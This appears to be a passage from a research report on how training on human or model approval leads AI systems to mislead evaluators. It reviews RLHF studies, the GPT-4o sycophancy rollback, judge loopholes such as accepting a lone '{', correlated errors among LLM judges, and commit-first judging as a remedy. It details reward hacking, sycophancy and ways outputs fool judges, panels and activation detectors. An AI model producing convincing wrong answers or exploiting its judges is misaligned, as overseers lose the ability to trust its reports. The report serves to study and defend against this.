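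Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers for the reading task, all native English speakers and most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and ten experienced Python programmers for the programming task, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had already dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round, including some who blindly agreed with the model. They paid more for correct verdicts, so the evaluators had good reason to try hard. Readers had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Nobody told either group whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

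RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and hardly changed correctness. The evaluators also made more mistakes than before.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate | Extra wrong outputs approved, per 100 | Extra correct outputs approved, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 11 | −5 |
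| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 8 | 1 |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14 | 0 |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations from the other figures, and they assume that correctness did not change at all. Each extra wrong output approved adds one approval and one error, while each extra correct output approved adds one approval and removes one error. The number of extra wrong outputs approved is therefore half the sum of the changes in approvals and errors, and the number of extra correct ones is half the difference. In programming, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

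The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise. With the general reward model, evaluators passed 70% of those wrong answers after RLHF. At that rate, even if evaluators passed every right answer, a pass would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1.4. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Some of those errors may reflect doubt, because "unsure" counted as rejecting the answer.

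Less effort doesn't explain the result either. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators did worse after RLHF, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people didn't drive the result. The evidence is weaker for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

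Wen and colleagues also ran a control with the same kind of training, but rewarded the model for actual correctness. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had when the reward was human approval. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the larger increase. In the reading task, the model trained for correctness often gave unconvincing explanations, and evaluators chose "unsure", so a developer who compared the two models by human approval could easily have kept the misleading one.

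### How wrong answers became convincing

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented before RLHF was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. One question asked what would follow if money moved to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. In other cases, the trained model picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so checking that the quotation was real did not help.

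The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards the model usually stuck to one answer, and its reasoning errors, such as subtle confusion about causation, were harder to spot.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though those tests were not in the model's training. In one example, evaluators rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the tests in APPS, but accepted the trained model's program for the same problem, which passed only 26.8%.

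Part of the reason was that the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, which were the checks most like the training reward. Evaluators also tended to scan for lines that would crash in unusual cases, such as code that reads the item two places back in a list when there may not be one. The trained model produced fewer such lines.

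Wen and colleagues tried to catch such outputs with a detector that examines the model's internal activity instead of its text. The detector they adapted scores 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, where guessing gives 50%, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. A detector that works on deliberately planted deception may therefore miss errors that training has accidentally made convincing.

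### What the reward model could not check

How accidental the errors were is now in dispute. In their 2026 ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the experiment's code. They had reproduced the experiment in order to build on it. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy slipped, but each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

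Chandna and colleagues propose that missing information was the cause. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. Wen and colleagues list these inputs in an appendix, without the story among them, but do not discuss the omission. The model being trained also lacked information, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the shortened stories, it classified roughly 86–88% as not containing enough to settle the answer. In those cases, the model being trained had to guess the answer and argue for its guess.

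They then re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward model and several changes. Both models received the whole story. Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, which could not take in texts of that length. Llama 3.1 reasoned before answering, instead of choosing an answer and then justifying it. The reward model's instructions also distinguished quotations that occur in the story from those that don't, a direct check for invented evidence.

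With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. A training curve in the appendix runs from 36% to 70%. The paper reports no reward hacking, which it defines as training reward rising while accuracy falls.

This is a strong objection to the original reading results, but the re-run covers only one of the three settings and involves no human evaluators. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and an audit depends most on how many of those wrong answers people pass. Nobody measured whether that number would now rise or fall. Training can improve a designer and still make its remaining failures more convincing, as in the last row of the first table on transit plans.

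The cause is also less settled than Chandna and colleagues suggest when they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. After they went back to the shortened stories and took the story away from the reward model, but kept the new language model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return. So the missing story explains why the model failed to learn the task, but something about the older model or its instructions must have contributed to the reward hacking. Their definition of reward hacking also sets a narrower test than the original finding, because approval can rise and wrong answers can become more persuasive without accuracy falling.

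They did not re-run the programming task. The original code for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Computing the programming reward did at least involve running each program on two real tests, so the programming result is probably the stronger part of the original evidence, even though it had only ten evaluators.

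According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they limited the information by design, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. The original team still calls the deception unintended because they neither asked for it nor rewarded it directly, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier study also lacked the full story but had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. Chandna and colleagues regard the omissions as bugs that a developer would normally want to fix.

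Both sides have a point. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions that neither it nor its reward model could answer, so the effect size in the reading task is a poor estimate for careful training. But in many real cases, the people who score a design lack what they need to judge it. Reviewers of a transit plan who have a map and average journey times but no simulation are in much the same position as the reward model in the reading task, which did not have the story.

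Both sides accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead the people who give it. They disagree about how often and how strongly ordinary training produces misleading behavior. Their experiments suggest that training on approval damages human checks most when the training signal can't reflect whether an output is correct. When the reward was correctness itself, the model improved with little harm to evaluators' ability to check its work. When the reward was passing two easy tests, the model learned to write incorrect programs that passed easy tests. When the reward model had no access to the story, arguments became more convincing but answers did not improve, and accuracy rose by 23 points once it was given the story. Because the experiments used different tasks and models, this is an interpretation of several results, not a measured relationship.

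The human evaluators in the reading task had access to the story but were still misled. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a person can read perhaps a fifth of such a passage in three minutes. The evaluators depended on the model's account for most of the text, as the reward model did for all of it.

### Ratings from users

Chandna and colleagues think the stronger evidence of misleading behaviour comes from commercial products, where the training signal includes ratings by users rather than by paid annotators. OpenAI has described one such case. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says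 the symptoms included flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about advice before acting on it.

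The update passed each check for a different reason. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But such tests include thumbs-up ratings, so part of the audit used the same kind of judgement that had just been used in training. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the A/B test.

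Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were thinking of tone and style and did not name sycophancy, but their unease, which did not come from user ratings, turned out to be the most informative evidence the company had. OpenAI released the update because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the A/B results look good.

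The episode is limited evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, made several changes at once, and gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much of the increase came from the ratings. The problem was also easy to see once many people were using the model. By the Sunday after the release, two days of use had made it clear, partly through user feedback. Flaws that take years to appear, such as a timetable without slack, would not be found so quickly.

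Controlled studies provide evidence for one step in that argument, the claim that people rate agreement too highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers in two experiments, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and morals more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

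In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked with an AI in one of four styles: baseline, objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The baseline scored highest on both satisfaction and trust. The objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26. Its odds of leaving people less confident were also about five times the baseline's, though that estimate is very uncertain. People seem to give lower ratings to an AI that contradicts them, but beyond a certain point more flattery may not raise ratings.

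Some people distrust agents that always agree with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), one participant compared such an agent to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, and several others said much the same. Ten complained that overly agreeable agents argued poorly. But thirteen liked an agent that acknowledged their view before challenging it, so a system could please raters like these by agreeing less openly. Training on their ratings might remove crude flattery and keep the kind they don't recognise, much as RLHF removed crude mistakes from programs that were still wrong. None of the three studies trained a model on its participants' ratings, so they measure a bias in the training signal but not how much training would amplify it.

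### Research ideas before and after the work

Research proposals are more like a transit plan than answers to reading questions or chatbot replies are, since reviewers must judge them before anyone has carried them out. In an earlier blind comparison, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts (5.64 against 4.84). *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested such ratings against completed projects. Researchers carried out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 human ones, spending roughly 100 hours on each, and 58 reviewers then judged the results.

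Before execution, the AI's ideas were rated more likely to be effective than the human ideas, with an average of 6.00 against 4.83. After execution they scored lower, 4.13 against 4.78, though that difference was not statistically significant. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the results as a fall in overall score of 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas. Excitement scores fell by 1.76 points for the AI's ideas and rose by 0.08 for the human ideas.

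The people who carried out the projects changed around three details of the experiments per project, but not the underlying methods. They also dropped a planned evaluation with human participants from six of the AI's projects, and this might have made the finished work look weaker. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* repeats the comparison without those six, and scores for the AI's ideas still fall significantly more on all four measures.

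People judged both stages, so the later score is not the same as true quality, but the second group could see experimental results while the first had to speculate. The reviewers of the proposals overrated the AI's ideas far more than the human ones, and we cannot tell from the study how much of that comes from training on approval. A model trained only on the text of many successful proposals might also produce proposals that overstate how well their ideas will work.

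## When the second judge makes the same mistakes

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so many developers have large language models (LLMs) score the outputs of other AI systems. Researchers call these models LLM judges. They seem to make independent audits cheap, because a developer can train a system using one company's model as the judge and then have another company's model inspect the results. Whether this works depends on which of the first judge's errors the system learned to exploit, and whether the second judge makes the same ones.

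### How training finds a judge's errors

Some automated judges accept a lone opening brace, "{", or the words "Thought process:" as the answer to a mathematics problem, even when they have the correct answer for comparison. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of these flaws a system would learn to exploit.

At each step of their training runs, the system wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, 256 answers in total. The judge accepted or rejected each one, and training made the accepted answers more likely. A flawed pattern can only spread this way if the system already produces it occasionally and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates:

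exposure = propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is the share of the system's answers that show the pattern before this training starts, and the false-positive rate is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is the product of the two, and multiplying it by 256 gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. Suppose a judge accepts "{" on 90% of problems, but the system writes it in only 3 of every 1,000 answers. The pattern then earns about 0.7 rewards per step. If 4% of answers merely claim to be correct, and the judge accepts half of these, they earn about 5. The second pattern should spread first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

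The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges, in 36 main runs. The model almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so in most runs the team planted 14 of them during a preliminary round of training, at different doses. The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in 6 of the 12, and propensity alone in 2. In six further runs, the team planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six.

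Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so a reward counts for more when few answers earn one. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer has a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems (a weight of about 1.9) and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones (about 0.7). A wrongly accepted answer therefore changes the system most when few correct answers are accepted.

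A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of its safety. The system exploited a verifier that was 97.9% accurate in all three runs on hard problems, but it exploited the 93.3% accurate model from which that verifier was built in only one of three. The more accurate verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the earlier model.

A second judge could work very well for flaws this crude. One of the seven judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted the answer "{" on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, a related model that the team checked but did not train against, never accepted it, so it would have rejected every answer from a system that had learned to write only "{".

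These are small models, and the team planted the flaws. The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only which known pattern becomes dominant first. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it, and a more capable system might find patterns that nobody thought to list.

### Errors that carry over to other judges

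Convincing wrong answers are harder to catch than stray braces, particularly when the judge has no correct answer to compare them with. Zhou (2026) studied this case in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* using self-play, in which one model writes answers, judges them and then trains on its own verdicts.

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length before it answered, which kept its accuracy near 20% and ensured many mistakes. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 practice questions and scored them without an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. Zhou audited the trained model on 1,319 other questions by comparing its final answers with a key that was never used in training or included in any prompt.

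The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but the judge passed more of them. The wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than before and cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic errors, so longer or fancier answers do not explain the rise. As a control, Zhou ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed.

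That gap follows from three numbers. Let a be the system's accuracy, t the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. The judge passes a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is at + (1 − a)f. Subtracting the true accuracy gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t).

Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, so the gap was already 0.51. Training raised f to about 0.9, and the gap grew to 0.735. Since f cannot exceed 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap, the gap can never be larger than 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong.

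Zhou calls this ceiling a falsifiable bound, but that overstates it, because the ceiling also follows from the fact that no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. The measurements are more informative because they show how close training brought the gap to the ceiling. With reasoning suppressed, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791. When the model could reason first, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 84%, and the gap was 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was 89% accurate and the judge slightly underrated it. A judge has little room to overrate a system that is nearly always right, so the danger is greatest where the system is working near the limit of its ability.

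Zhou then had judges that were not used in the training assess the same answers. The table shows how often these judges passed wrong answers before and after the self-play, in one of Zhou's three repetitions. The likelihood ratios follow from Zhou's figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% → 91% | 1.5 → 1.1 |
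| Qwen3-14B, same family, larger | 57% → 77% | 1.7 → 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, another company's model | 48% → 57% | 1.6 → 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, another company's model | 76% → 92% | 1.3 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% → 55% | 1.7 → 1.2 |

The system learned to write errors that its own judge accepted, and Llama and Gemma also accepted those errors, although neither had been used to train it. Llama passed fewer wrong answers than the other single judges, but it got worse at judging correct answers too, accepting only 65% of them after the self-play, down from 75%.

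### Why a panel did not help

The panel passed 55% of the wrong answers, hardly fewer than Llama alone, even though requiring all three families to accept an answer should make an audit much stricter. That was the lowest rate of the three repetitions, which averaged 65%.

Shared errors are only part of the reason. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the chance that all three would pass a wrong answer after training would have been 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%. The same calculation for answers from before training gives 24%. So the self-play did harm mainly by making each judge more likely to pass this system's wrong answers, and the remaining overlap between the judges' errors added eight percentage points.

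Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Write s for plausibility and qᵢ(s) for the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer with that plausibility. Assume that every qᵢ rises with s, or at least never falls, and that the judges' remaining mistakes are independent once s is fixed. The probability that all of them accept is then

E[ q₁(s) q₂(s) q₃(s) ] ≥ E[ q₁(s) ] E[ q₂(s) ] E[ q₃(s) ],

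where E is the average over wrong answers. The left side is usually larger because the three factors tend to be high for the same answers.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a system's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all three would accept one wrong answer in eight. Instead, all three accept 36%, almost all of them plausible. If training then makes 95% of the wrong answers plausible, the same panel accepts 69% of all wrong answers.

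Majority voting would not solve this, and neither would any other rule under which an extra vote in favour can never turn a pass into a failure. If every judge is nearly certain to accept an answer, any such rule will nearly always pass it, unless the rule would reject even a unanimous yes. This argument assumes that the judges are judging only by plausibility. It would not hold if a panel member rejected answers for some other reason, such as a correct recalculation that gave a different result.

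When Zhou used the panel's unanimous acceptance as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. Accuracy did not change. Using several judges during training therefore made another judge less useful afterwards.

Panels did better on computer programs that nobody had optimised against a judge. There, a panel of three passed 16% of wrong programs, while its strictest member alone passed 26%. The panel's rate was still 2.4 times what it would have been if its members had made mistakes independently.

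Selecting outputs by a judge's ratings can inflate its pass rate even without training. Zhou also had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and kept the one its judge rated highest. With a single program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With the best of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the chosen programs were hardly better than the single ones.

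The result is less certain than the Qwen3 figures suggest. Zhou repeated the self-play with Gemma as both writer and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy, and in the other two it did not rise. Most of the training evidence also comes from one kind of task, under conditions designed to produce many mistakes.

### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's test, a judge told to solve the problem itself before scoring the answer still passed 71.9% of the trained system's wrong answers. The judge could read the candidate answer while it worked, and Zhou argues that it drifted towards that answer, an effect known as anchoring.

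Zhou then kept the candidate answer in view but made the judge write down a definite answer of its own before comparing the two, and accept the candidate only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% on a sample of 128 questions, which amounts to about one wrong answer getting through. When the judge solved the full set of 1,319 questions without seeing the candidates, it passed about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. A pass then had a likelihood ratio of around 80, compared with 1.1 when the same model scored the answers by looking at them.

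If a commit-first judge reaches its own answer independently of the candidate, it can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions, which Zhou puts at 7%. The judge that was only told to solve the problem had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, which is 64.9 percentage points above this limit, so its verdicts cannot have been independent of the candidate answers it was reading.

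Zhou converts this excess into a minimum amount of information. Let S be the judge's own answer, A the wrong candidate and Q the question. Then

I(S; A | Q) ≥ 2Δ² nats,

which is 0.84 nats here, or 1.2 bits. To see why, compare the answers the judge gives after seeing a particular candidate with those it gives to the same question on average over candidates. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Seeing the wrong candidate cannot raise the chance of repeating it by more than this distance, so the distance must average at least Δ. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a distance of d requires at least 2d² nats. The average of the squared distances is never smaller than the square of their average, so the information is at least 2Δ².

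This quantity measures how much the candidate influences the judge during the audit. It differs from the overlap that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, which is what a system has learned about its judges. The figure of 0.84 nats is also valid only if the judge worked out an answer and accepted only exact matches. The judge was told to solve the problem, but it returned a score, and it may have rated the candidate on appearance without solving the problem. In that case the judge was still not independent, but the 0.84 nats would not measure anything about its answers.

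Commit-first judging also gave a training reward that the system could not exploit. The system was rewarded when its answer matched a solution written without seeing that answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three repetitions. However, the system's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly the same.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the system it was auditing, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. A city that needs a powerful AI system to design its transit network probably doesn't have a judge that could design a better one. In the repetition with Gemma, the solving judge could write up to 2,048 tokens with its reasoning switched on, while the scoring judge was limited to 256, so some of the improvement there may come from having more room to think.

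Committing to its own solution first can make a weak judge less accurate. In the programming test with 16 candidates, this requirement widened the gap between a small judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 59 to 64 points, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. For a larger judge, the gap narrowed from 38 to 23 points.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy with much more capable models and found both outcomes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them through a widely used evaluation package. Each run had 12 rounds of eight candidates (96 in total), and the two best from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of a candidate's score came from the judge and half from tests available to the search. Separate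 tests, whose results the search never received, measured whether the program was correct. Gozel counted a candidate as a flawed pass if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the separate tests.

One task was to merge time intervals that overlap or touch. With the package's ordinary judge, 90 of 96 candidates were flawed passes in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second. The winning program also merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the responsible line, correctly described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, flawed passes fell to 0 in both runs.

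The remedy made things worse on another task, reading durations written as text, where flawed passes rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations that it should have rejected, so a candidate could match it by making the same mistake. One run ended with programs that passed two thirds of the separate tests, as the judge's own solution did, while the evaluator's score was 0.99. The other run mostly recovered. When the judge commits to its own solution first, the candidate can no longer mislead it, but over many rounds the candidates can drift towards the judge's mistakes.

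To predict which of these will happen, Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve the task several times and checking its solutions with tests it never sees. This cost about 15 pence for all four tasks. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its success there looks partly lucky. If it had committed to one of its wrong solutions, flawed programs might have matched that solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 flawed candidates of 96. Neither model ever solved the duration task.

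This is a small study. Only two of the four tasks showed any effect, and all the models came from one company. Gozel ran the main comparison twice on those two tasks, but the result for Haiku as a judge comes from a single run. All four tasks also failed an admission rule that Gozel had set in advance. Gozel reports this and attributes it to a badly designed rule. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in showing that they need assessing, but Gozel also published the tests and run records, so others can recheck the counts.

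Gozel also examined the default judge settings in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 applicable settings used commit-first judging. Nine used the version that Zhou had found ineffective, in which the judge works through the problem while seeing the candidate. All nine derive from one prompt, which Gozel traced through a spelling mistake copied from it.

### How alike the mistakes of different models are

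A commit-first judge passes a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the system. How often this happens depends on how often the judge is wrong on the questions the system gets wrong, and how often the two then choose the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

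Suppose a judge also gets half of the system's failed questions wrong. If it chooses the same wrong answer as the system on 60% of those, it passes 30% of the system's wrong answers, compared with about 17% if they agreed only by chance. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. But a tempting wrong option is just as much of a problem in an audit.

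Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who picks a judge because it comes from a different company could easily end up with a near copy of the model that produced the design.

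The same study used some of the models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever their own answer was wrong. A commit-first judge would therefore reject some of the best work of a system better than itself.

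Simple agreement rates also count the answers that both models get right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score they call CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would by chance both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.653. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent mistakes would produce, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the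 models are.

Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this remained true after the team accounted for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B on the multiple-choice version of the questions, answering 41% correctly compared with 51%.

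Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, which agrees with the leaderboard results. More capable judges may still pass fewer wrong answers, because they get fewer of the system's failed questions wrong, which lowers their false-positive rate. But on the questions they do get wrong, they are more likely to choose the same answer as the system. Neither study shows which effect is larger in general. All nine of Goel and colleagues' judges date from 2024, so their exact figures may not hold for current models.

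### When another judge does add something

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) report an improvement that remained when they changed the judge. They used an automated search to rewrite the instructions of a research agent, a system that looks up sources and writes a report with citations. The agent and most of its evaluators ran on OpenAI models. On 500 tasks about topics not used in the search, the agent's score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The team then had Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, score the citations on 12 of the tasks. The improvement was 0.129 by Claude's scores and 0.069 by the original judges' scores.

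Twelve tasks are too few to show that the improvement was larger under Claude, but the results are some evidence that the search had done more than find a weakness in OpenAI's models. The scoring differed from Zhou's in ways that probably helped. One part automatically checked whether each cited page existed, another compared the final answer with a known one, and the judges assessed whether each source supported its claim. The search had also tried only seven versions of the instructions, which is much weaker optimization pressure than training a model.

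One member of the team also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The OpenAI judge and Claude each agreed with the human about whether the source supported the claim on 80% of the pairs that could be compared. When the OpenAI judge disagreed with the human, it was mostly because it accepted sources that were on the right topic but did not support the exact claim. If an agent learned to cite such sources, Claude's scores would show this only to the extent that Claude is stricter than the OpenAI judge.

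The form of the feedback also mattered. When the search received only one overall score, instead of separate comments on links, relevance and support, the agent did slightly worse on unseen topics than it had before the search.

Some evidence also supports using panels of judges to train models. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with scores from different judges, all following the same marking guide. The model scored 0.307 on a medical test when trained on the average of two judges' scores, Gemini's and DeepSeek's, and 0.338 when trained on DeepSeek's alone. Averaging the two judges' scores but leaving out the answers on which they disagreed most, about 5% of the total, raised the result to 0.347.

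Their best method also gave more weight to confident judges. It scored 0.364 on the medical test, but GPT-4o-mini marked that test and was also one of the two judges used for the confidence weighting, so the audit was not fully separate from the training. On a science test with known answers, which needed no judge, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, so the panel may well have been better, but not by much.

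Ignoring disagreements removes errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that both make. In the experiment, for example, the untrained model's answers hit a length limit about 4% of the time. After training with a single judge, this rose to 16% with Gemini, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with an open model from OpenAI. The judges came from three companies, and training against any of them made answers longer, so a panel drawn from these four would have little disagreement about length.

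Testing a second judge before relying on it is therefore worthwhile, and general agreement with good labels is not enough of a test. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores across 5,000 prompts. When this judge picked the best of four answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. Much of the correlation came from prompts that tended to receive good or bad answers from every model. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking the judge directly which was better raised this share from 21% to 61%.

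That test involved no training against the judge. For a system trained on approval, the most useful test sample is the wrong outputs it produces after that training, labeled by a source that neither judge influenced. Zhou's Llama judge passed 48% of the wrong answers from before the self-play and 57% of those from after it, so a developer who had tested it only on the earlier answers would have overestimated how many of the later mistakes it would catch.

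## Sandbox runs and tests on unusual inputs

The engineers in Kumar and Garrabrant's account have no collection of plans already known to be good or bad. Instead, they test the system in a sandbox on an invented city, and also on much stranger cities. Both tests change the system's input, but in this account the evaluator stays the same, because people still decide whether the plan looks good.

### Looking at a plan and simulating it

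Nobody builds the designs produced in a sandbox, so engineers can safely find out whether the system returns an unreadable file, spends twice the budget or runs a line through a lake. A pass rules out failures like these, at least for similar inputs, because any reviewer would notice them. It doesn't rule out a timetable without slack, because reviewers who would approve that timetable for a real city will also approve it for an invented one.

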